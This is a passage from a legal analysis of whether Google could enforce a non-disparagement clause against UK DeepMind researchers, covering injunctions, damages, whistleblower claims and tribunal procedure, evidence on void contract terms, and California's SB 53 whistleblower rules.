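Google could point out that Luxembourg prosecuted Halet, whereas a Google researcher would face a civil claim on a contract she chose to sign. People can agree to give up some of their freedom to speak, and the European court accepts that employees owe their employers some loyalty. It therefore matters how freely the researcher agreed. According to Wilkins, many of the London staff signed the clause as a condition of employment. They were skilled people with other job offers, so they had some bargaining power,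 but someone who finds a promise of silence on page 20 of a standard contract agrees to it less freely than someone who negotiates it.

The researcher's Article 10 argument is simpler when she gives opinions about published facts. She has revealed no secret, so Google can rely only on its interest in protecting its reputation. The Convention strongly protects political speech, and whether armies should use AI is a political question.

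### Stopping her from speaking

A company in Google's position might prefer an injunction to damages. An injunction is a court order to stop doing something, and a person who disobeys it can go to prison for contempt of court.

English courts readily grant injunctions to enforce promises not to do something. In *Araci v Fallon* (2011), the jockey Kieren Fallon had promised to ride one horse in the Derby and not to ride a rival, but then agreed to ride a rival. Shortly before the race, the Court of Appeal ordered him not to, without first requiring the owner of the horse he had promised to ride to prove how much money he would lose. If a promise not to criticise were as enforceable as a promise not to ride, Google could seek the same kind of injunction.

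Section 12 of the Human Rights Act gives speech additional protection. Whenever a court considers an order that might affect freedom of expression, it must have particular regard to the importance of that freedom. If the company wants an order stopping publication before trial, it must show that it is "likely" to establish at trial that publication should not be allowed.

The House of Lords explained the meaning of "likely" in *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004). Banerjee had been the financial controller of a group that ran a Liverpool nightclub. When she left, she took documents that she said showed wrongdoing and gave them to a local newspaper. The Lords held that "likely" normally means more likely than not, and lifted the injunction against publication. They allowed a lower standard in some cases, such as when publication would be especially damaging or a judge needs a few hours to read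 the evidence.

A former Google employee would therefore start with an advantage. She could usually keep talking until the trial if the judge thought Google had a 40% chance of winning it. The trial might be a year away, and by then the public would have heard everything she had to say.

Courts still sometimes block disclosure. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), five employees had accused a senior executive of sexual harassment and racial abuse, and had settled their complaints for substantial payments under agreements that contained NDAs. The Telegraph wanted to publish the allegations. A High Court judge refused to stop it, but the Court of Appeal granted an injunction until trial.

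The judges thought the first court had given too little weight to the agreements. NDAs can help both sides end a dispute, the employees had taken independent legal advice, and the agreements left them free to make protected disclosures. Some of the complainants supported the injunction. Two days after the ruling, a member of the House of Lords, Peter Hain, used parliamentary privilege to name the businessman as Philip Green. The claimants dropped the case early the next year, so no court gave a final ruling on whether the NDAs would have kept the story out of the newspaper.

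*ABC* is the best precedent for Google, because it shows that a court can enforce a promise of silence even on a matter of obvious public interest. But the employees in *ABC* were paid specifically for their silence, after a dispute had arisen and a lawyer had explained the terms, whereas Google's staff accepted a general term before they knew what they might want to criticise. The information in *ABC* was also confidential, and publishing it would have affected the privacy of people who wanted it kept quiet, while an engineer would not invade anyone's privacy by saying that Google is wrong to sell AI to the Pentagon.

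In *Linklaters v Mellish* (2019), a former director at a large London law firm told the firm that he planned to speak to the press about its treatment of women. The High Court temporarily stopped him from revealing confidential details of particular complaints. The firm did not ask the court to stop him from sharing his general views about its culture. A sensible company would probably do the same with a departing AI researcher, asking the court to protect specific secrets but not to restrict her opinions.

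Defamation law would also make it harder for Google to get an injunction against criticism. A company that sues for defamation must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss, and it loses if the statement is true. Courts also very rarely stop an allegedly defamatory statement before trial when the speaker says she will prove it is true. A non-disparagement clause seems to let a company avoid all of these rules, but judges are wary of attempts to do that. In 2010 a judge refused the footballer John Terry a privacy injunction, partly because he appeared to be more worried about his reputation than his privacy. That reasoning does not fully apply to Google's staff, since Terry had no contract with the people he wanted to silence.

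The order would also be hard to write, because an injunction has to be clear about what a person must not do. "Do not criticise Google, except by making protected disclosures" would leave her to guess how a tribunal would apply six sections of the 1996 Act, and she could be jailed if she guessed wrong. A judge might well refuse an order in those terms and ask Google to list the statements it objects to.

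### What damages Google could prove

Damages for breach of contract normally put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept the promise. Google would have to show that it lost money and that this researcher's criticism caused the loss.

It would be difficult for the company to prove that a former engineer's criticism caused it a loss. Other factors move Alphabet's share price every day, and customers who leave seldom cite a newspaper interview as the reason. If she criticised a contract that 600 of her colleagues had already opposed, the company would have to separate the effect of her words from theirs. Without proof of loss, a court would award a nominal sum, perhaps a few pounds.

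Google might do better if a major customer wrote to say that it was cancelling a contract because of what she had said, since the loss could be enormous and easy to trace. But that would be unusual, and the customer would more likely be reacting to a specific factual claim than to a general opinion. The more serious the facts, the better her chance of showing that she made a protected disclosure.

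Courts can sometimes award money without proof of ordinary loss. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords made the Soviet spy George Blake give up money his publisher owed him for his autobiography, because writing it broke a promise to the British intelligence service. The Lords stressed that the remedy was exceptional. In 2018 the Supreme Court accepted that a court may sometimes award the fee the claimant could reasonably have charged for releasing the other side from a promise. It gave confidentiality agreements as an example, because confidential information is a kind of asset. A promise not to criticise looks less like an asset, so Google would have trouble claiming a fee for it. A researcher paid a large advance for a hostile memoir has more reason for care than one who gives unpaid interviews.

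### What Google's promise is worth

Whether a court would hold Google to its assurance to former staff depends partly on the exact wording, and accounts of it differ. Breese writes that Google "will not enforce" the clause, and Ette Media writes that it "would not be enforced". The A.V. Club reports that Google doesn't plan to enforce the clause against former staff, and Radar Digital reports that the company does not apply it to them.

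The first two are promises about the future. Plans can change, and describing a present practice doesn't commit anyone to continuing it. A researcher who wants to rely on the statement should try to get a copy of the executive's exact words.

A company that clearly says it will not use a contractual right may waive it, or give it up, at least for a time. A related rule, promissory estoppel, stops someone from going back on a clear promise not to enforce a right if the other person has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. The modern rule comes from the *High Trees* case of 1947. A landlord had halved the rent on a London block of flats because few people wanted to live there during the war. The judge, later Lord Denning, said the landlord could charge the full rent again once the flats had filled up, but could not have claimed the missing rent for the war years.

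Suppose a former researcher reads Google's promise in November and gives a critical interview in December, and Google withdraws the promise the following March. Google almost certainly could not sue her over the December interview, because she had relied on the promise when she gave it. The promise would probably not protect an interview she gave that June. A company can usually withdraw this kind of promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, as long as the other person can return to her earlier position without unfairness, and she could do that by no longer giving interviews. But if she had turned down a job to spend two years writing a critical book, a court might not let Google withdraw the promise.

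Google's promise gives less protection to people who had already spoken. Liguori gave interviews before the promise became public, so she could not have been relying on it. She also criticised the company months before she resigned, and the promise as Breese reports it covers only criticism made after leaving. Google ordinarily has six years to sue for breach of contract. None of this makes a lawsuit likely. Google would look foolish asking a judge for an injunction just after saying publicly that it did not enforce the clause, and the judge could take that statement into account when deciding whether to grant one.

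It is also uncertain which companies the promise binds. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 does not let third parties enforce employment contracts against employees, so other companies in the Google group cannot use it to enforce the clause in hers. But if she agreed to a similar clause directly with the parent company, for example in a share agreement, an executive of another company in the group would not automatically have the authority to waive it. Her employment contract may also say that it can be changed only in writing. The Supreme Court held in *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018) that such terms are effective, so a remark at a staff meeting would not amend a contract that contains one. Estoppel might still help someone who had relied on the remark, but the court said this would require more than the informal promise itself.

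A signed variation avoids most of these problems. It would delete the clause permanently and would not depend on memories of a meeting or on whether the researcher had relied on what she heard. A careful version would release her on behalf of every company in the group and cover statements she had already made. A deed is the better choice for people who have left, because this type of formal document binds the company even though they give nothing in return. For current staff, continuing to work may be enough to make the change binding, but a deed would remove the doubt.

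A contract variation that removes the ban on criticism should change nothing else. If Google also used it to widen the confidentiality clause, staff might be able to criticise the company but be less free to warn anyone about it.

### Current staff

Even if a court deleted the whole clause, current staff would be less free to speak than former staff. Every employee owes the employer a duty of loyalty, even if the contract does not mention it. A researcher who spent her evenings urging customers to abandon Gemini would probably breach that duty. Under *Faccenda*, she must also keep more information confidential than she would after leaving.

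The duty lasts as long as the employment. Liguori, for example, was still an employee in the months between stopping work and formally resigning. Google's promise does not cover criticism from someone in that position.

The company also has a much easier remedy against current staff, because it can start disciplinary proceedings without proving loss or asking for an injunction. The researcher would then have to challenge the result at an employment tribunal. She could rely on the whistleblowing provisions if she had made a protected disclosure, but if she had only given an opinion, she would have to argue that dismissing her was unfair for other reasons.

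Loyalty to an employer does not require silence on every subject. In *Smith v Trafford Housing Trust* (2012), a housing manager wrote on his personal Facebook page that he disagreed with gay weddings in churches. His employer demoted him and cut his pay. The High Court ruled that this broke his contract, because the employer's conduct rules did not cover opinions he expressed moderately and in his own time. His damages were £98, because he had accepted the new job and could claim only the difference in pay for his notice period.

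Smith had not criticised his employer, so a Google researcher who criticised hers could not expect as much sympathy from a court. Tone would matter a lot. In *Palomo Sánchez v Spain* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the dismissal of trade unionists whose newsletter had carried a crude cartoon of a manager and two colleagues. A researcher who explains why her company should not sell AI to armies would be in a much better position than one who ridicules her boss.

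## Whether the protection works and whether void clauses still deter

A researcher who makes a protected disclosure can still lose her job. The 1996 Act then gives her a claim against her employer, and the value of that claim depends on what she must prove, how long she must wait and what it costs her. Researchers who think such a claim is worth little may obey Google's non-disparagement clause even where section 43J makes the clause void.

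### What a whistleblower can claim

Section 47B covers detriments such as a blocked promotion, an unwanted transfer or a disciplinary warning. Section 48 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* lets the worker complain to an employment tribunal, where the employer must show why it treated her as it did. Compensation can include a sum for injured feelings. She can also claim against the colleagues responsible. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that two oil company directors were personally liable for more than £1.7 million because they had arranged the dismissal of a chief executive who had made protected disclosures.

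Under section 103A, dismissing an employee mainly because of a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, so the employer cannot defend it as reasonable. The employee can claim from her first day in the job, and the Act sets no limit on her compensation. For ordinary unfair dismissal, the limit is currently a year's pay or roughly £120,000, whichever is lower. A researcher on £200,000 who took two years to find similar work would lose £400,000 in salary alone.

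A researcher who resigns has a harder case, because section 103A applies only to dismissals. She would have to prove constructive dismissal, meaning that her employer broke her contract so seriously that she was entitled to leave. Ignoring her safety warning, or signing a military contract she opposed, would probably not be a serious enough breach.

The Act also covers retaliation after the job ends. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), a woman who had left the bank in 1994 alleged that it later refused her a reference because of disclosures she had made. The Court of Appeal held that a former worker could bring such a claim. So a former researcher could claim if Google gave her a bad reference because of a protected disclosure. She could also argue that a threat to sue her over the disclosure was a detriment.

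She would usually have no claim against another AI company that refused to hire her. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) that the whistleblowing provisions do not generally protect job applicants, although NHS applicants have separate protection. A few companies employ many of the specialists in AI, so a researcher known for whistleblowing may struggle to find similar work.

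### Seven days to ask for interim relief

An employee who claims under section 103A can ask for interim relief, an emergency order that puts her back in her job or keeps her on full pay until the final hearing. If the tribunal granted the order and the hearing were 18 months away, the researcher on £200,000 would receive £300,000 in the meantime, which she would not normally have to repay if she lost.

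She has to apply within seven days of the dismissal. *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance from the Employment Tribunals' two presidents, says judges have no power to extend this deadline. If Google dismissed her on Friday 4 December, she would have until the end of Friday 11 December to find a lawyer and file the claim.

Before bringing most tribunal claims, an employee must contact Acas, the public conciliation service, and obtain a certificate. She can skip this step for an unfair dismissal claim that comes with a valid application for interim relief. But if she adds a complaint about an earlier detriment to the same form, she needs a certificate for that complaint, and the tribunal will reject it if she doesn't have one.

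The judge then asks whether she has a "pretty good chance" of winning, which means more than a 51% chance. The guidance describes it as "nearer to certainty than mere probability". The hearing usually takes place by video and lasts no more than three hours, with 30 minutes for each side to speak. Witnesses almost never give evidence, so an employee usually can't question a manager who denies retaliating. Most applications fail, but an employee has a better chance if she has a clear email reporting the danger and another clearly showing that her manager dismissed her for sending it.

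The tribunals used to receive perhaps 20 applications for emergency help a year across Great Britain. Most offices now receive about that many each month, often with signs that the applicant used AI to write them. Judges postpone other hearings to make room, so everyone else waits longer.

### Proving that the disclosure was the reason

A whistleblower who shows that she made a protected disclosure can still lose if the tribunal accepts that her employer acted for another reason.

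*Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011) set the test for detriment claims. Three nurses at a walk-in centre reported that a colleague had exaggerated his qualifications. They were right, but other staff took his side, and relations became so bad that managers moved two of the nurses and stopped giving shifts to the third. The Court of Appeal held that a worker wins if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how the employer treated them. Even under this generous test, the nurses lost because the tribunal had accepted that the managers only wanted to end the conflict. Parliament responded in 2013 by making employers liable when colleagues retaliate, unless the employer took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

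The test for dismissal is stricter, because the disclosure has to be the only or main reason. If a company cut a researcher's bonus partly because she reported a danger and partly because she missed a deadline, she could win a detriment claim. If it dismissed her mainly for the missed deadline and only slightly for the report, she would lose under section 103A.

In large companies, the manager who wants somebody gone is often not the one who signs the dismissal letter. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019). Kamal Jhuti, a new recruit, told her line manager that a colleague seemed to be breaking the rules on customer discounts. The line manager pressed her to withdraw the allegation and then falsely portrayed her performance as poor. A second manager, who never saw the evidence about the disclosures, dismissed Jhuti in good faith. The court held that the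 line manager's hidden reason was the real reason for the dismissal, so the dismissal was automatically unfair.

*Jhuti* would help a London researcher if her manager invented complaints about her work and a restructuring committee in California then chose her for redundancy. She would still have to prove that the complaints were invented, and the evidence might be messages that only the company holds. The ruling mainly concerns managers senior to the employee, so it is less certain to help if a rival on her own team misled the committee.

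Employers can also argue that they objected to how the worker raised the concern. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), Kong, the bank's head of financial audit, warned that a standard contract gave too little protection against certain risks. Her warnings were protected disclosures. The head of legal, who was responsible for the contract, felt that Kong had attacked her professional competence and said she could no longer work with her, and the bank dismissed Kong. Her section 103A claim failed because the Court of Appeal accepted that the managers had acted because of how she behaved towards a colleague, not because of what she disclosed.

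The court told tribunals to examine such explanations closely, with good reason, because it is difficult to tell a colleague that her work is dangerous without upsetting her. If employers could always justify a dismissal by pointing to the upset, section 103A would protect only workers whose warnings upset no one. But banning this defence entirely would go too far, because an employer could not discipline a worker who screamed at a colleague for an hour if she had also mentioned a safety risk.

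Courts can also treat how a worker gathered evidence as separate from the disclosure. The teacher in *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, then told the head what he had done. The Court of Appeal ruled that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not the warning. An AI researcher who opened restricted files to check whether a model had failed a safety test could lose for the same reason, even if her suspicion was correct.

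The engineer whose claim Foxglove announced in May could face this defence too. Google could argue that it objected to the handing out of leaflets to colleagues, whatever the leaflets said. A researcher who sends one calm email to a manager, using only documents she is allowed to see, gives the company much less conduct to object to.

### The time limit has doubled

Kong also brought a complaint against the head of legal for mistreating her. The tribunal found that it had merit but that she had missed the deadline, which was then three months.

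They now have six months, because the extension in the 2025 Act has taken effect. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a union notice, says that the new limit covers most tribunal claims about events on or after 1 October 2026. The 2025 Act extends the limit for both detriment and unfair dismissal claims. An employee dismissed on 30 September had until 29 December to claim, while one dismissed a day later has until 31 March 2027. Section 111 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, as it stood on 10 September, still gives three months, so older copies of the law are now misleading.

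Acas conciliation can add to this. Thompsons' *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase* notes that it can now last up to 12 weeks, but advises workers to gather evidence when the incident happens. A tribunal can accept a late claim only if bringing it in time was not reasonably practicable. The seven-day limit for interim relief has not changed.

Changes to ordinary unfair dismissal law will also help some whistleblowers who cannot prove the employer's motive. An ordinary claim does not require a protected disclosure, but employees currently need two years' service to bring one. The UK government's *Factsheet* explains that the 2025 Act cuts this period to six months and removes the cap on compensation. Mishcon de Reya's *Employment Rights Act hub* dates both changes to January 2027, with the six-month period applying to dismissals from 1 January.

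Kong won her claim for ordinary unfair dismissal because the bank had handled the dismissal badly, but the cap limited what she could recover. From January, a researcher in her position could win full compensation without showing that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. An employer has to prove its reason for dismissing anyone who has served the qualifying period, whereas a newer employee who relies on section 103A has to prove the reason herself. More researchers will therefore have the easier burden, because they will qualify after six months in the job.

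### Nobody has to investigate the danger

A tribunal can rule on how an employer treated a worker, but it cannot order Google to repeat a safety test or delay a model. Part IVA of the 1996 Act does not require an employer to investigate a disclosure, reply to it or have a whistleblowing policy. Regulators impose such duties on banks and some other businesses, but Britain has no equivalent regulator for AI laboratories.

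A prescribed person also has no duty under Part IVA to investigate disclosures. Most must publish an annual report on the disclosures they receive, without naming anyone. A claimant can tick a box on the tribunal form to have her allegations sent to a regulator, which decides what to do.

A researcher could win her case and receive a large award while the company releases the model she warned about unchanged. The risk of such an award gives employers some reason to take warnings seriously, but a weak one if a release is worth billions. She also has a claim only if her employer retaliates against her, not if managers simply ignore her report.

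### How often claims succeed

The previous government commissioned the most recent official study of the law, Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025). In *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, Paterson picks out two of the study's criticisms: only around 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed in employment tribunals, and a claimant's legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds.

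Parties settle many employment claims and claimants withdraw others, so the 4% figure doesn't mean that tribunals reject the other 96%. Some of the strongest claims never reach a hearing because the employer pays to avoid one. A settlement that compensates the worker well is a kind of success, but a worker who accepts £5,000 because she can't afford a lawyer hasn't had much protection.

The law also encourages weak claims. Someone with a year's service cannot yet claim ordinary unfair dismissal, so she has a reason to describe an ordinary workplace dispute as whistleblowing. That reason will mostly disappear in January. If the success rate then rises, it may be because fewer people bring hopeless claims, not because tribunals have become more sympathetic. The current 4% success rate includes these weak claims, so it may understate the chances of a researcher who has a dated test report and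 a manager's angry reply.

Even claimants who win can lose money, because employment tribunals rarely order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs. A researcher who spent £80,000 on lawyers and won £60,000 would be £20,000 worse off.

She would also have a long wait. The backlog of claims by individuals was more than 45,000 in 2025, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. Whistleblowing cases tend to need long hearings, which are the hardest to schedule. Jhuti's case is an extreme example because it went to the Supreme Court. Royal Mail dismissed her in 2014, and she waited almost a decade for an award of about £2.3 million. AI companies replace their models so often that a tribunal might consider a researcher's warning long after the model had gone out of use.

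Grant Thornton reached no formal conclusions about whether the law works and made no formal recommendations. Part of its evidence came from interviews, and the Department for Business and Trade says in a disclaimer to the report that it cannot validate what the interviewees said. The study is therefore better evidence of what people involved in whistleblowing think is wrong than of how often each problem occurs. The government accepts at least part of the criticism. The minister Kate Dearden told an MP that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025).

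Tribunal statistics leave out everyone who never makes a claim. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), by the University of Greenwich and the charity Protect, then called Public Concern at Work, covered a wider group by analysing 1,000 cases from the charity's advice line. In 74% of them, the whistleblower said that nothing had been done about the wrongdoing. Managers had given no response in 60%. Employers had dismissed 15% of the callers and taken formal action short of dismissal, such as discipline or demotion, against 19%.

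Protect found similar problems in 638 cases about Covid-19 in 2020. Callers said that employers had ignored 41% of the concerns, and 20% of the callers had lost their jobs. Both samples exaggerate how badly whistleblowing usually goes, since a worker whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to phone a charity. They also rely on workers' own accounts. Still, they suggest that being ignored is more common than being sacked, and the 1996 Act offers nothing to a worker whose employer merely ignores her.

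### Whether people obey terms that no court would enforce

The best evidence on void contract terms comes from American research on noncompete clauses. Some states, including California, do not enforce these clauses against ordinary employees, but employers there still use them. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara studied the clauses' effects in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), using a 2014 survey of about 11,500 US workers.

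Workers with noncompetes were less likely to leave their jobs, and those who left were more likely to join a company that did not compete with their employer. The researchers found this pattern both in states that enforce noncompetes and in states that do not. Workers with noncompetes looked for jobs and received offers at similar rates to other workers, but when a competitor made an offer, they often gave the noncompete as an important reason for turning the offer down, even where the clause was void. They were more likely to give that reason if they thought their employer was likely to sue or a court was likely to enforce the clause.

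This was a survey, not an experiment, so some of the difference may have another cause. Employers may use noncompetes for workers who would have stayed anyway. That explanation fits less well with workers' statements that the clause made them refuse a job.

In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr report that about 70% of workers with unenforceable noncompetes wrongly believed a court would enforce them. They told some workers the correct rule for their state, and those who learned that their noncompete was unenforceable said it would matter less to them if a competitor offered them a job. The experiment measured what workers expected to do, which may differ from what they would do with a real offer and a threatening letter from their employer.

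Meirav Furth-Matzkin found a similar effect among American tenants in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019). She presented participants with a dispute over a cost that the law placed on the landlord. They were far more likely to accept that they had to pay if their lease contained an unenforceable term shifting the cost to the tenant. Like many workers, these tenants treated the contract as a statement of the law.

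### How far this carries over to speech

Void bans on criticism probably deter people more than void noncompetes do. Someone who obeys a void noncompete gives up a better job, so she has a strong personal reason to check whether it binds her. A researcher who keeps quiet about a dangerous model gives up very little herself, because a warning would mostly benefit strangers, so even a small fear of a lawsuit might silence her.

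She can, however, criticise her employer anonymously, which isn't possible when joining a competitor. DeepMind staff are also highly educated, and many could afford an hour with an employment lawyer, so their mistaken beliefs about void clauses should be easier to correct than those of the average American worker in 2014.

The correction is more complicated than "Your noncompete is void", which is easy to understand and rely on. Google's clause is void only where it would prevent a protected disclosure, so an honest adviser has to explain what counts as information, who may receive it and what "reasonable" might mean to a tribunal. Some researchers would feel less free after that conversation. And if Google sued a former employee for breach of contract, the case would probably go to the civil courts, where the loser normally pays much of the winner's costs. Even a researcher who was 90% sure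 of winning might not want to risk losing her house.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, studies speech directly. It covers three American states that restricted employers' use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. After the restrictions began, workers' reviews of employers on the website Glassdoor became more negative, so the NDAs had apparently discouraged criticism even where it could be made anonymously. But these laws changed what employers could enforce, and they attracted publicity. The study is therefore good evidence that silencing terms suppress criticism, but weaker evidence that they do so when they are already void.

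Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on British non-disparagement clauses. The American evidence makes it likely that Google's clause deters some lawful warnings, but it cannot show how many.

### What DeepMind's staff and leavers have done

The two current employees who spoke to the Washington Post about the clause did so anonymously. This is consistent with the clause deterring people, but they would have had good reason to stay anonymous without it, because employees who criticise their employer in a newspaper risk discipline under almost any contract.

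Several people who left in 2026 spoke publicly under their own names. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AI safety and alignment, announced his resignation on X and LinkedIn in September. According to Kanchwala, he wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that nobody yet knows how to reliably train AI systems to want what humans want. He called on AI companies to slow their race, accept more transparency and agree on a pace that society can safely absorb.

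About three weeks before his own post, Josh Engels had left DeepMind's artificial general intelligence safety team to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kanchwala reports that Engels warned about companies using AI to build ever more capable AI before anyone knows how to do so safely.

As reported, neither warning mainly criticised Google, so the clause might not cover either. The incident Chughtai cited involved OpenAI's agents, and Engels said he had enjoyed working at DeepMind. Their posts don't show whether the two men had nothing worse to say about Google or chose their words with a contract in mind.

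Alex Turner's departure is better evidence that leavers can criticise the company itself. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that Turner published a long account on 15 July, after more than two years of safety research at DeepMind. He wrote that Google had handed over its AI without restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying", and that its contract terms were "even weaker than OpenAI's". He also described trying to get Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to stop the deal. A clause banning criticism would cover most of this.

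It is unclear whether Turner, Chughtai or Engels had UK contracts. DeepMind also employs researchers in the United States, and the disputed clause is known only from British contracts. If all three worked under American terms, their openness is not evidence of whether the British clause deters people. Liguori, who certainly had the clause and spoke anyway, is the clearest case of someone it did not deter.

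Google is not publicly known to have sued a former DeepMind employee for criticising it. This supports the company's statement, reported by Radar Digital, that it does not apply the restriction to people who have left. But there would also be no lawsuits if the clause frightened everyone into silence, or if former employees obeyed warning letters that never became public. The public cases leave out people who wanted to speak but decided against it, so they cannot be used to estimate how well the clause deters criticism.

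Google's promise not to enforce the clause against leavers may provide better evidence over the next year, because it resembles the experiment in which Prescott and Starr told workers their rights. If the clause had been deterring people, more former staff should start criticising the company by name, particularly those who left years ago and have no recent quarrel with it. If few do, the clause may never have mattered much, or former staff may not trust the promise. Interviews could help show which explanation is right.

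## How California's SB 53 differs from UK law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, protects some employees who report that an AI model could cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It lists specific dangers that a London researcher has to fit into the general categories of section 43B. However, it protects far fewer people than UK law does, and it doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

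Most of SB 53 concerns what AI companies must publish. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as one where companies are trusted to design their own risk management and government bodies can verify their claims. Ziosi notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Officials can't easily verify a claim about an unpublished test, so they depend partly on employees to tell them when such a claim is false.

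### Which companies and models it covers

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

Google easily meets the revenue test. Outsiders can't readily check whether it meets the computing test, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, but Google has since released more powerful Gemini models.

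SB 53's publishing duties apply only to models above the computing threshold, but its whistleblower provisions also let an employee of a frontier developer report a catastrophic risk from a smaller general-purpose model.

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced that Newsom had signed more AI legislation on 30 September 2026. Californian laws signed on that date normally take effect on 1 January 2027, so anyone relying on SB 53 after that should check whether its wording has changed.

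### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 gives its main protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or property loss.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that this could include everyone who works on information security, because they guard against theft of the weights. It could also mean only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A speech recognition engineer who comes across an alarming test result probably isn't covered under either reading. British law would protect her just as it protects the safety team.

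Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill in early September 2025, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. AI companies often pay contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, so the change excludes some of the people most likely to find dangerous behaviour. In Britain, many contractors who do the work personally count as workers under the 1996 Act.

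Employees outside the covered group have narrower protection. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblowing law, protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency or a manager, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. The speech engineer would therefore be protected if she reported that her company had broken SB 53, but not if she reported that it was lawfully building something dangerous.

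### How large and how probable the harm must be

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

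- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the US federal government and information that is already public in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

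SB 53 covers improbable disasters better than section 43B does. Under SB 53, a researcher who sees a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill a million people has to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, rather than argue about whether the harm is "likely". A company could reply that a 2% risk is immaterial, but few people would accept that with a million lives at stake.

UK law covers smaller harms than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does. If a medical chatbot were likely to kill ten patients by recommending the wrong doses, a British worker could report this as a danger to health. A Californian employee couldn't report it as a catastrophic risk, because ten deaths are below the 50-person threshold and bad medical advice isn't on SB 53's list. Even 500 deaths might not qualify, because the threshold applies to a single incident and the patients would die in separate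 ones. The Institute for Law & AI criticises both the threshold and the single-incident rule, and contrasts them with New York's general whistleblowing law, which covers serious danger to one person.

### The duty to follow a safety framework

Employees can also report breaches of the publishing duties without having to show that anyone is in danger. The most important duty requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from models it uses internally.

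A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, but it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

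The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each breach of these duties. The maximum in the earlier bill was $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

These rules give legal force to a company's promises, but the company decides what to promise. "We aim to test where appropriate" gives an employee much less to report than "we will test for biological risks before every release." A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An employee who reports a skipped test could therefore learn that managers had dropped the requirement the week before and still had three weeks to announce it.

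### Recipients and the internal channel

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The standard is the same for all these recipients, whereas the 1996 Act requires more confidence from a worker who goes to a regulator than from one who tells her manager.

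SB 53 does not define "federal authority". The term probably includes the Commerce Department, whose scientists test advanced models, so a Californian researcher may be able to report to government experts of a kind that Britain's list of prescribed persons has lacked. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress, whereas a British worker can sometimes go to an MP.

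SB 53 doesn't protect an employee's disclosure to a journalist, a campaign group or the public, even if managers and the Attorney General have ignored her and people are about to die. The 1996 Act could protect her in that situation.

SB 53 sets requirements for internal reporting that UK law doesn't impose on AI laboratories. A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and tell its officers and directors about reports and responses at least quarterly. If a report accuses a director, the company doesn't have to share it with that director.

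Anonymity may be hard to preserve. If only six people saw a test result, managers can guess who reported it, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to look for the source. SB 53 also lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief.

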